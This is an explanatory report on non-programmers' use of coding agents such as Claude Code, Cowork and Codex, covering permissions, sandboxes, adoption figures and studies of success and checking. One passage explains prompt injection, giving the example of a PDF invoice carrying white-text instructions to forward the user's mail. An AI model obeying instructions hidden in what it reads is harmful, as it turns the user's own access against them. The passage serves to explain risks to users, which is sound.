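# Coding agents in the hands of non-specialists: adoption, oversight and safety

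## What is a coding agent, and what can it do on a person's computer?

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read and change files, run commands and act on the results until a task is complete. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. The agent software turns some of that text into actions on a computer. The developer Michael Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, compares the model to a brain and the agent software to a body. Companies first built these products for programmers, who wanted a tool that could edit and test code. Software that can run commands can also rename photographs, fill in a spreadsheet or search an inbox, and by 2026 the same companies were selling it for office work.

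The products differ mostly in where they run and how much technical detail the user sees. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, began as a terminal agent, which takes requests typed into the terminal, the text window in which programmers give a computer commands. OpenAI's counterpart is Codex. Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work are desktop agents for office work. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Cowork uses the architecture of Claude Code without the terminal. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work, which has Codex technology built in, in July in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). OpenClaw is a free, self-installed agent that runs on the user's own machine, so it stops when the computer is off, as NewsX noted. App builders such as Replit and Lovable work through a web browser. The user describes an app, and the service writes, runs and publishes it on the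 service's own computers. This lowers the risk to the user's files but raises the risk to people who later use the app.

### The working cycle

A user with no programming knowledge might have a folder of 140 receipts, some PDFs and some phone photographs, and want the receipts in a spreadsheet and the folder tidied. A plain chatbot can explain how to build the spreadsheet or write a program for the job, but the user must then work out how to run that program. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a coding agent differs because it has tools, meaning actions such as opening a file or running a command, without which the model can only respond with text.

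An agent handles the same request in a cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's Codex. The software combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this text to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the software to do something. The software carries out any tool call, adds the output to the end of the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. The user then reads that final message, perhaps that the spreadsheet is ready and the receipts are in folders by month.

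With the receipts, the first tool call would probably list the folder's contents. The software returns 140 file names, and the model requests the contents of a few files, then writes a short program to extract dates and amounts. If the program stops at a receipt with no readable date, the software sends the error message back to the model, which writes a corrected version for the software to run. *What Claude Cowork Actually Does*, Toback's post on a Duke University site, describes a similar real case. In February 2026, Toback gave Cowork a purchasing-card receipt, and it ran a script in the programming language Python, hit an error, fixed the script and produced the finished files. Toback concluded that Claude's ordinary chat page could have written nearly the same script, and that the benefit of Cowork was that it could also run it.

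A coding agent can take many actions in response to one request. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's own analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that each user message led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. Software workers were the largest occupational group in that sample.

During a long task, an agent can lose instructions the user gave at the start. The text the model receives grows with every action, and a model can take in only so much at once, so the software eventually replaces the record with a shorter summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost at that point. For example, an opening instruction to "keep everything from 2024" could be missing from what the model receives many actions later. For Claude Code, Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules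 in a file named CLAUDE.md, but this is little help to users who have never heard of the file. Cowork has a settings box for standing instructions.

Chatbots and agents are also getting harder for users to tell apart. Anthropic is merging Cowork with ordinary chat on its individual paid plans, so any conversation can turn into a task of this kind, and some people will be running an agent without having chosen to.

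### The commands, and which of them a user can undo

The table illustrates a plausible set of actions for the receipts on a Mac or Linux computer. A model might well choose others.

| Action | What it does | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| `ls Receipts` | Lists the names of the files in the folder | Nothing on the computer changes |
| Open `IMG_4471.jpg` | Passes the contents of one receipt to the model | Nothing on the computer changes, but the contents have gone to the provider's servers |
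| `pip install openpyxl` | Downloads and installs extra code for making spreadsheets | Mostly: the user can uninstall it, but anything the code did while running stays done |
| Save `make_sheet.py` | Stores a program that the model has written | Yes, with Claude Code's rewind feature |
| `python3 make_sheet.py` | Runs that program, which reads the receipts and creates `expenses.xlsx` | Partly: the user can delete the new file, but an older file of the same name is gone |
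| `mkdir Receipts/March` | Makes a folder for March | Yes, by deleting the empty folder |
| `mv Receipts/IMG_4471.jpg Receipts/March/taxi.jpg` | Moves a receipt and renames it | Usually, by hand, if someone knows the old name; if March already held a `taxi.jpg`, that receipt is lost |
| `rm Receipts/*copy*` | Deletes every file with "copy" in its name, bypassing the Trash | No, except from a backup |
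| Email `expenses.xlsx` to a bookkeeper | Sends the file from the user's account | No |

The `rm` line, which looks like a sensible way to clear out duplicates, would also delete a file named "photocopy of rent receipt". Someone who does not know that the asterisks stand for any run of characters could not predict this.

Claude Code's rewind feature could recover the little program but not the receipts. It saves snapshots of files so that the user can return to an earlier state, but it tracks only changes made with the agent's own file-editing tools, not changes made by commands. Anthropic's *File checkpointing* adds that rewinding does not undo creating, moving or deleting folders.

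The main check before an agent acts is the permission prompt, a request for the user to approve or refuse the action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, `ls` runs without a prompt because it only reads, but edits and most other commands need the user's approval. The user can approve an action once or save an allow rule, which lets the same class of action run without a prompt from then on. Prompts vary in how much they reveal. For example, the prompt for `python3 make_sheet.py` shows the program's name but not its code, which is in the file.

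Other settings remove many of these prompts. Anthropic's Accept Edits mode lets the agent run `mkdir`, `mv` and `rm` inside the working folder without asking, so the deletion in the table would go ahead without a prompt, and rewind could not undo it. Current versions of Claude Code default to auto mode, Anthropic's form of automated review, in which a second model allows or blocks actions in place of the user. Cowork requires the user's permission before it permanently deletes a file, but Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* makes an exception for computer use, in which the agent reads screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard.

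### Whose access the agent uses

An operating system controls what a program may open, based largely on which account started it. When a person starts an agent on their own computer, its commands run under their account and have the same access they do. Anthropic tells users that Claude Code can run any command they could run themselves. For the owner of the receipts, that access includes the tax folder, the family photographs, any office drive the laptop connects to, and the internet.

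How easily an agent can read saved passwords depends on where they are stored. It can read a list of passwords in a document as easily as any other file. Password stores such as the Mac's Keychain encrypt their contents and can require separate approval, but many programs keep login keys in ordinary files. On Linux, Claude Code stores its own keys in a file that only the user's account can read. This keeps out other people who use the machine, but the agent's commands run under that same account.

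Starting the agent inside the receipts folder restricts it less than a newcomer might expect. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before its file tools go outside that folder, but Anthropic notes that an approved command can write anywhere the user's account can. Approving `make_sheet.py` therefore allows whatever that program does, in any folder. Lynch, an experienced programmer trying a coding agent for the first time, looked for a setting to control which files it could open and was surprised to find none.

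Granting access to specific folders limits what an agent can reach. Cowork now runs its tasks on Anthropic's servers and reaches the user's computer through a desktop app, and only in folders the user has connected. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* explains that if the user closes the app, the task continues but cannot reach the computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* says that ChatGPT Work cannot directly open files on a computer from the web or a phone, but the desktop version can with permission. Cowork can read, change and delete everything inside a connected folder, and Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* warns that users may not understand how much access they are granting. Computer use, however, is not confined to connected folders.

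Anthropic lists receipts as a suggested task for Cowork, but it also advises users to avoid granting access to financial documents. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* likewise tells people to keep financial records and passwords out of any connected folder. The practical approach is to copy the receipts into a new folder and connect only that folder, so that a mistaken `rm` command deletes copies rather than originals.

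A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. Even an approved command must stay within those limits if it runs inside the sandbox, though the user can usually agree to widen them or to let a command run outside. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* explains that the operating system enforces the sandbox, while Claude Code checks permission rules inside its own program. Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default, with no network access and with permission to write only in the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It prompts the user before crossing either limit, according to OpenAI's *Permission modes*. For a time, Codex had no sandbox on Windows, and users had to approve nearly every command or let Codex run everything, as Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective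 sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*.

Claude Code users have to turn the sandbox on themselves. As of May 2026, its default settings let commands read nearly the whole computer, but write only in the working folder and contact only approved internet domains. Under those settings, `make_sheet.py` could read the tax folder but could not change it or send it to an unapproved domain unless the user approved an exception. It could still delete every receipt, because the receipts are in the working folder.

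A connector gives the agent access to an outside account such as email, a calendar or a company database. If the user connects an email account so that the agent can look for missing receipts, the agent can read the mail and may be able to send it. A sandbox on the laptop may not restrict this access. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to Codex's own command tool, and that tools from elsewhere must supply their own safeguards. Users can set limits on the connector itself. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* covers settings for when ChatGPT may read a connected account and when it may act in it, and Cowork users can require approval for a single tool, such as the one that sends email. Anthropic reviews connectors before listing them in its directory but does not audit their security.

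Browsers raise the same issue, since a browser signed in to a bank or a shop gives an agent that uses it the user's access to that account. The browser built into Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* is separate from the user's own logins, but users can import cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in.

This access is riskier because of prompt injection, in which an agent reads instructions hidden in a web page, file or message and follows them as if they came from the user. This is possible because the contents of a receipt enter the same body of text as the user's request. A PDF invoice from a stranger could contain an instruction in white text to forward the user's mail. According to Anthropic, an attack can succeed only if the agent can read material from outside the sources the user trusts and can do something harmful. An agent that reads only scans of the user's own paper receipts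 does not meet the first condition, but one that can read the user's inbox and send mail meets both.

### Who counts as a non-specialist

In this report, a non-specialist is someone who runs a coding agent without professional training in software. But the term can also mean someone who works outside software, someone who cannot read code, or someone who knows little about the task itself. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions treats occupation and task knowledge separately. It counts a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing contract clauses under legal occupations, and it counts an accountant who has never used Python as an expert at the task if they can state exactly which reconciliation rules the script must enforce.

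That accountant could check the receipts spreadsheet well and would notice a refund entered as an expense, but knowing accounting wouldn't help them judge the deletion command `rm Receipts/*copy*`. A software engineer who has never kept accounts might stop the deletion but miss the refund, and a student new to both fields would have to take the whole job on trust.

Anthropic inferred users' occupations from signs such as file names and vocabulary, and their task expertise from how they framed and checked the work. Neither rating measures whether a user can read a command. A physicist who has programmed for twenty years would be counted among users in non-software jobs, so that group includes some people who can read code.

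## How have coding agents spread to people who do not program?

People who do not program started using coding agents before companies made versions for them. According to Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026), the company was surprised by how many people who had never opened a terminal used Claude Code in 2025 to organize folders, remove duplicate files and write spreadsheet formulas. Others found the terminal intimidating, so Anthropic built Cowork to offer the same abilities through the chat window they already knew.

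### From the terminal to the chat window

Cowork began as a trial for Mac users subscribed to Max, one of Anthropic's higher-priced plans. Later releases removed the need for a higher-priced plan, a Mac or any installation. The dates for Anthropic's products in this table come from the company's *Release notes* (2026).

| Date | Release | What changed for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Codex | OpenAI offered a coding agent, at first only in the terminal |
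| 12 January 2026 | Cowork | Max subscribers with a Mac could use an agent without the terminal |
| 16 January 2026 | Cowork on the Pro plan | A cheaper subscription was enough |
| February 2026 | Codex desktop app | Mac users could install Codex as an ordinary app |
| 9 April 2026 | General release of Cowork | Cowork left its trial stage, on Windows as well as Macs |
| 7 July 2026 | Cowork on the web and phones | Users could start a task without installing a desktop app |
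| 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | ChatGPT gained an agent for office tasks |
| 16 September 2026 | Cowork in any Claude conversation | Pro and Max users gradually stopped having to choose an agent mode |
| 21 October 2026 | Claude Duet | Pro and Max users could try a "proactive agent" |

On 9 July, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6, launched ChatGPT Work and merged the separate Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app, 董 reported for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. People who had only ever asked ChatGPT questions now had two agents in the same app, and the difference between them was not obvious. OpenAI presented Codex as the agent for programming and Work as the one for research and files, but a week later the Chinese technology publication 字母榜 pointed out in *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) that both could read files, use tools and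 run long tasks.

OpenClaw, an agent that users install themselves, also spread in early 2026. Personal agents, which handle a person's own errands and messages, followed in the autumn with OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse. Claude Duet is another personal agent from this period.

### How many people use them

OpenAI has announced user counts for its agents every few weeks. In early March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1.6 million weekly users of Codex and more than a million downloads of its month-old desktop app. Weekly users later rose from 3 million to 4 million in two weeks, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users*. On 2 June, OpenAI announced more than 5 million in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

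From July, OpenAI counted users of Codex and ChatGPT Work together. That total passed 10 million a week by 21 July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). OpenAI announced the newest count at its developer event at the end of September, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The two agents had more than 35 million weekly users, about 3% of ChatGPT's total of more than 1.2 billion.

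The rise from 5 million to 35 million does not measure the growth of one product. 字母榜 complained in July that OpenAI had not explained what a person must do to count as active, and that outsiders could not distinguish people who had moved over from Codex from ChatGPT users who had triggered an agent feature for the first time. OpenAI also reset everyone's usage allowance and suspended a five-hour limit on several paid plans when the total reached 6 million, and it gave out more resets at 7 and 8 million. Because a new model, a new product and free extra use all arrived within days of each other, the July figures cannot show how much of the growth came from putting the agent in a chat window.

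OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026), the report behind the June announcement, gives a better basis for estimating how many users were not programmers. It puts "knowledge workers" at about 20% of Codex users and "personal users" at more than 5%. Together, that is about a quarter of the 5 million weekly users, or 1.25 million people. If the same share had held in September, almost 9 million of the 35 million users would have been in these two groups. The real number was probably higher, because OpenAI designed ChatGPT Work for office tasks.

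Some of these people can program, however. OpenAI counts product managers, designers and academics as knowledge workers, and the report's examples also include data scientists, who usually write code at work. The group is better described as people who use Codex mostly for something other than software development.

OpenAI also reported that knowledge workers were taking up Codex more than three times as fast as developers. This compares growth rates, and developers were a much larger group, so Codex could have been gaining more developers than knowledge workers even as knowledge workers' share of users rose. For example, if a group of 750 developers grew by 10% and a group of 200 knowledge workers grew by 30%, there would be 75 new developers and 60 new knowledge workers.

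Anthropic's study of Cowork sampled May 2026 sessions from more than 600,000 organizations, so at least that many used Cowork within a three-week period. Anthropic cautions that the sample does not reflect total use or growth.

### OpenAI's usage paper

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on who uses Codex. All six authors are affiliated with OpenAI, including two university researchers who worked on the paper as paid contractors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, pointed out that every measurement comes from OpenAI.

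The paper compares three groups: people on personal plans, people on business plans, and OpenAI's own staff. Software labelled each request as developer work, general knowledge work or personal use, so the researchers did not have to read the requests. Each user then received the label that was most common in their requests over 30 days. "Non-developers" are the users labelled as knowledge work or personal use.

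These labels describe what people asked for, which is a poor guide to whether they can program. An engineer who used Codex only for memos that month would count as a non-developer. A shop owner with no training who used it to build a stock-tracking app would probably count as a developer, because the request was for software. The second error matters more here because it removes from the non-developer group many people who practise vibe coding, making software by describing it to a model and reading little or none of the code. When the labels were compared with the job titles of a small sample of employees, more than 90% of engineers were labelled developers and more than 90% of sales staff were labelled knowledge workers. But that check could not test how the software labels an untrained person building an app at home.

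OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary for the public, reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026 the number of non-developers using Codex rose 137-fold on personal plans, 189-fold on business plans and 12-fold among OpenAI staff. The company suggests that the staff figure is lower because its own non-developers were already using Codex more than most people in August 2025.

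The 137-fold rise also started from a small number, which makes a large multiple easy to reach. OpenAI's summary does not give that number, but it can be roughly estimated from the June figures by dividing 1.25 million non-developers by 137, which gives about 9,000 people. The real figure could easily have been double that, because the multiple covers people active over 28 days, while the 1.25 million covers people active in a week and includes business users. Even so, very few non-developers were using Codex in August 2025.

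Some of the growth also came from OpenAI making Codex available to more people. Around the launch of the Mac app, the company opened Codex to its Free and Go plans, whose users would have needed a higher plan to use it the previous August. It then released a Windows app and an update for knowledge work.

The way users were labelled may inflate the multiple further. The growth chart is based on a 3% sample of users, each labelled from their requests in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. If these labels were also used for the earlier months, anyone who tried Codex in August 2025 but had given up by the following May would have no label and would be missing from the starting number.

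The paper's figures on the share of people using Codex are easier to interpret and much less dramatic. Among people on personal plans who used either ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days before the June cut-off, fewer than 1% used Codex, compared with 17.3% on business plans. Almost all of OpenAI's staff used it every week.

Johnston and colleagues also divide Codex users into finer categories. The categories outside software development add up to almost 40% of users on personal plans and about 30% on business plans, compared with the quarter that OpenAI had announced earlier that month. The reason for the gap is unclear. If the finer categories cover more than a week, they would include more occasional users, who are probably less likely to be developers. For now, a reasonable estimate of the non-developer share of Codex users in June 2026 is between a quarter and two fifths.

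### What people use the agents for

Most Cowork tasks are ordinary office work. For its study, Anthropic sampled 1.2 million sessions from 11 to 31 May 2026 and used an automated system to sort them into 20 categories. The largest category, at 33.4% of sessions, was business process and operations. It includes combining scattered updates into one report, building checklists for new employees and reconciling spreadsheets. Content creation and copywriting, which covers drafts, slide decks and proposals, came next at 16.4%.

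Nearly one session in six was technical work, even though the product is for people who avoid the terminal. Software development made up 8.7% of sessions, and running software and servers made up another 7%. Research accounted for 6.4%, data analysis for 5.8%, extracting information from documents for 4.1%, sales work for 4% and personal assistance for 3.8%.

The study's design limits what these shares can show. The categories describe the work, so they don't show whether an accountant or a programmer ran a given session. No category covered finance, marketing or human resources, which Anthropic thinks is partly why the business operations share is so large. The company capped the number of sessions it collected per hour, which gives busy hours too little weight. It chose the dates because the shares had shifted around 11 May, apparently after a change in its labelling system. Since the shares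 changed a lot within a few days without any change in what users were doing, small differences between categories may not be meaningful.

OpenAI's knowledge workers also use Codex mostly for documents, but many have it write code. OpenAI reports that in a given week, 72% of them use it to produce reports, contracts, images, spreadsheets and similar work, 46% have it write or change code, and 47% use it for "engineering operations", a category of technical support work. The report gives the example of a product manager who builds a dashboard instead of asking another team for one. Since some of these users can program, the figures do not show how many people are running code they cannot read. But they do suggest that using an agent for office work often leads to using it for software.

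Users are also handing over larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person working without AI. In December 2025, 35.4% of the sampled users made at least one request estimated to take an hour or more, and by May 2026, 70.2% did. The share making at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The sample was 0.1% of people on personal plans who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data, including developers, and OpenAI describes the estimates as directional rather than exact.

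OpenAI's two June publications give different impressions of how many people run several agents at once. According to its report on knowledge work, roughly half of all Codex users run more than one task at some point during the day. In the usage paper, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI had no overlapping tasks in an entire week. The paper's measure excludes overlaps of less than 30 seconds and counts only tasks in separate conversations, which may explain part of the difference.

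Codex does not always take actions on a computer when people use it. In the week before 11 June, it used at least one tool in 60.3% of its turns, where a turn is one request and the work that follows it. In many of the other turns, people were probably just asking questions. ChatGPT used a tool in 21.9% of its turns, so some people who never opened Codex also had a model take actions for them, such as searching the web.

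### Subscriptions and employers

Many people received a coding agent as part of a product they or their employer already paid for. Anthropic added Claude Code to every standard seat on its Team plan in January 2026. In February it began selling its Enterprise plan online without a sales call, with a single seat type that included the chatbot, Claude Code and Cowork, so a company that wanted only a chatbot also got two coding agents. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Cowork's file organizing, document writing and data extraction overlapped with the products of dozens of start-ups, whose founders worried about competing with a feature of a larger product.

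OpenAI reaches people who do not program through ChatGPT's huge audience. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar (2026) writes for the company that people who know ChatGPT from home bring that familiarity to work, and that free access supported by advertising helps them discover where AI is useful. This is a sales argument, but some data supports it. In OpenAI's study of people on personal ChatGPT plans, users had tried roughly twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up as in their first month. The study covers ChatGPT as a whole rather than the agent alone, but if people keep trying new things in the same window, some of them will come across the agent without looking for it.

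People who could not install a desktop app can now use Cowork on a phone or in a web browser, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*. Many office workers are in that position because employers often prevent staff from installing software on work computers.

Employers can speed up this spread considerably, and OpenAI is the clearest example. In January 2026, its legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April, about 20% of the text that models produced for them came from Codex rather than ChatGPT, and within another month the share was about 75%. During this period, the company ran training sessions, regularly collected feedback and did not limit staff usage. Few other employers have as much in-house expertise or as strong an interest in the product.

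Elsewhere the change has been slower and more uneven. Codex produced only 1.9% of the text that the average legal worker on a business plan got from OpenAI's two products, but 17.6% of the text that legal workers got as a group. Johnston and colleagues explain that most people in these jobs do not use Codex at all, while its few users rely on it heavily.

Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle for larger firms. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reported, citing Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, that Claude Enterprise users who do not code average under $75 a month. That figure covers people who may use the chatbot, Cowork or both, so it is not the price of running an agent.

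Employers also decide what the agents can access. Since April, administrators on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to turn Cowork on for some teams but not others. In July, Anthropic let its Microsoft 365 connector send email and change files, but staff can use these features only after an administrator approves them. Individual subscribers have no administrator and make these choices themselves.

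Users share working methods through skills, which are saved instructions for a particular task. A colleague who understands a monthly report can write a skill for it, and others can then run the task without knowing how it works. The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. These figures include skills that OpenAI supplies with Codex, so only part of the rise reflects sharing between users.

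Tutorials and online communities probably helped too, but it is hard to say how much. Anthropic offers an introductory course on Cowork, and OpenAI has urged governments to pay for AI training through schools, community colleges and libraries. The two companies' studies sort use by task and type of account, so they do not record how people first heard of an agent or who taught them to use it.

### Students, researchers and small businesses

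There is less evidence on people outside offices, and most of it comes from small parts of the same company data. OpenAI's usage paper groups students, teachers and academics into one category, which makes up 7% of Codex users on personal plans and 2% on business plans. On personal plans, it is the largest category outside software development. The category does not separate first-year students from experienced researchers, and students who mostly ask Codex for help with programming assignments may be counted as developers.

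Education accounted for 2.4% of the Cowork sessions in Anthropic's study, but the study covered organizations rather than individuals, so it probably missed many students who pay for their own subscriptions. Dartmouth, Syracuse and the University of Vermont have published guidance on Anthropic's agents, which suggests that people on their campuses use them, though not how many.

In the OpenAI data, hobbies and creative projects were the main use for only about 2% of Codex users on personal plans, and self-teaching, personal finance and entertainment for about 1% each. OpenAI reported in June that the number of personal users was growing more than four times as fast as the number of developers, though from a small base.

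Small businesses are harder to identify in the data. OpenAI's paper would put a café owner in a different group depending on whether they subscribed to a personal or a business plan. Anthropic did not break down its 600,000 organizations by size.

OpenAI's report on knowledge work describes a few cases. Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor at California State University, has Codex write scripts that update assignments and calendars on a course website, and estimates that this saves four to five hours a week. A co-founder of Proaction, a five-person start-up that helps companies manage their vehicles, uses Codex to turn conversations with customers into working demonstrations. Luke Xing, who has hearing loss in one ear, described the problem to Codex in plain language and built a desktop app that tests his hearing and adjusts the sound. OpenAI chose these cases to promote Codex, and does not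 say whether any of the three could already program.

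## How well do people without programming training direct these agents?

People who work outside software get what they want from a coding agent almost as often as software workers do, but people who know little about the task itself do much worse. Both findings come from Anthropic's June 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and its model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the sessions from their transcripts. The researchers saw only totals for groups of users. The sample leaves out automated jobs and sessions run inside other companies' programming software.

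### How the model scored each session

The model first assigned the user to one of 23 occupational groups from US labour statistics. Anthropic instructed it not to treat writing code as a sign of a software job. About 70% of sessions contained enough clues for the model to name an occupation.

It then rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating took into account how the user framed and checked the work, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them.

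Anthropic's strictest measure of the outcome is "verified success". A session counts only if the model judged that the user achieved their goal and the transcript contains at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests, a commit (a saved version of the code) that matches the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. Even among expert sessions, only about a third meet this standard. A session may not count if the user gets a good spreadsheet and closes the window without confirming that it worked.

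The model also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. In the receipts folder example, the owner would decide that the spreadsheet needs a date column and that the duplicates should be deleted. Claude would probably choose the command that deletes them, and that decision could destroy a file.

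Experts set off more work with each message than novices did. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, and a typical expert prompt to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this difference seems to come from the kind of work experts do. When Anthropic accounted for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the expertise scale added only 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

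### Occupation and knowledge of the task

The table sets Anthropic's two main comparisons side by side.

| Users | Sessions compared | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software occupations | Those that produced code | 34% | 89% |
| Other occupations | Those that produced code | 29% | 88% |
| Novices at the task | All with a clear goal | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate to expert at the task | All with a clear goal | 28–33% | 91–92% |

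The gap between occupations is small on either measure. It stays about the same when sessions without code are included, with verified success at 30% for software occupations and 26% for the rest. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of software workers, and managers scored slightly higher. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at delegating, or may be more likely to tell Claude when they get what they asked for. If the second explanation is right, verified success partly measures how people talk to the agent. The measure may also undercount successes by people outside software, who probably make fewer commits and run fewer tests.

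Most of the gain from task knowledge comes between novice and intermediate. Anthropic compared sessions with the same type of work, subject, estimated value and month, and separated software workers from everyone else, so the gap between novices and intermediates is not just a result of novices choosing different tasks. But some of the gap may come from the scoring. The model that scored the sessions rates users as more expert if they ask Claude to run tests, and it also counts passing tests as evidence of success. This can't easily explain the gap in partial success, which requires no such evidence, although the same model scored that too.

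Novices did especially badly once something had gone wrong. In sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user, Anthropic found that novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. It counted a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and no code had been written, which happened in 19% of novices' troubled sessions and 5–7% of everyone else's. The experts' troubled sessions involved tasks worth about twice as much, which suggests that novices got stuck on easier work.

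Anthropic concludes that coding agents are making a coding background less relevant to successful programming. A laboratory study gives some reason to doubt this. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) had 100 students in Zurich complete the same three tasks, building or extending small web apps by describing them to a model. The students never saw the code, and a researcher graded the apps without knowing who had made them. Students who did better on a computer science test made better apps, with a correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with writing skill was 0.29. Computer science scores alone accounted for about 15% of the variation in app grades, and the two skills together for about 21%.

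The link with computer science remained after the researchers accounted for general reasoning ability. The code was hidden, so these students were not doing better by reading it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that they may be better at breaking a problem into parts, or may know more of the vocabulary for describing what a program should do. Frequent use of language models did not seem to provide the same advantage, since more frequent users made slightly worse apps.

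The results may differ because Anthropic's users chose their own tasks. If people mostly attempt what they think they can manage, a lawyer and an engineer could have similar success rates on very different tasks. The Zurich study used a model from May 2025, and newer models may cope better with vague instructions. All the students had also taken an introductory computer science course, so the study cannot show how someone with no training would have done.

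### Why success is not evidence of safety

A session can satisfy the user and still do damage. Suppose the agent produces the receipts spreadsheet but deletes "photocopy of rent receipt" while clearing duplicates from the folder. The user opens the spreadsheet, sees the right totals and replies "Perfect, thanks." The model could rate this session successful and count the reply as confirmation, which would make it a verified success even though the file is gone. An app could also pass all its tests while letting strangers read customers' records. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not observe what happened after the sessions it studied.

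For the same reason, novices' low success rate does not show that they cause more harm. For example, a novice who gives up before the agent has changed anything has failed at the task but caused no harm.

Errors in software can be hard to notice because the screen looks right. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) call these "silent behavioral failures". They had Claude, the open model DeepSeek V3 and the app builder Lovable each make four web apps, with three rounds of changes after the first version. The researchers wrote down how each app should behave before generating it, then checked the results by hand. They found 23 distinct failures. Every system and every type of app had at least one.

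All three systems made an image gallery that saved favourites by their position in the list rather than by image. The favourites worked when the user clicked them but could point to different pictures after the page reloaded. All three also made a task board with a rule against moving a task straight from "not started" to "finished", then lost the rule when asked to turn the board into a whiteboard. A user who had tested the rule in the first version would have had little reason to test it again. The researchers wrote the requests themselves, so the 23 failures do not show how often this happens to real users.

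Asking a model to look for mistakes helps, but it does not catch them all. When Vir and colleagues planted 30 faults in working apps, the best model found 26. Their own tool, which checks whether the code meets requirements the user specifies, such as that clicking a button must change the total, found all 30. However, the planted faults were of a kind the tool was built to detect, and it could fully check for only 11 of the 23 failures that had arisen naturally.

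Users can also finish a task without understanding the result. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Agent users with weaker web programming skills produced code as accurate as the stronger students' but understood less of it. Students who pasted in the task description or automatically accepted the agent's edits also tended to understand less.

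These students had more than five years of coding experience on average, so someone with no training would probably understand even less. Balepur and colleagues argue that understanding helps people prevent disasters such as a deleted database, but they did not test this.

### How people check the work

People with little programming experience seem to know that AI-written code can be wrong, but many cannot do much about it. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who practise vibe coding, recruited through a website for paid research participants. A third were non-developers, with no formal programming training or professional experience. Another third were novices who had done tutorials, coursework or small projects, and the rest were professionals. All three groups gave similar answers about the code's quality, generally considering it useful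 for quick prototypes but often flawed.

The groups differed more in what they did when something broke. The table gives each group's median answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, paraphrased | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
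| When there is an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The similar answers in the first two rows may describe different kinds of checking. A professional who reports reviewing code carefully can read it, but a non-developer who gives the same answer may mean that they clicked through the app and it seemed to work, which would miss a favourite that changes after a reload. The survey did not ask people what they looked at, but it did ask how often they checked code before using it. About 45% of professionals said always, and non-developers were the only group in which anyone said never.

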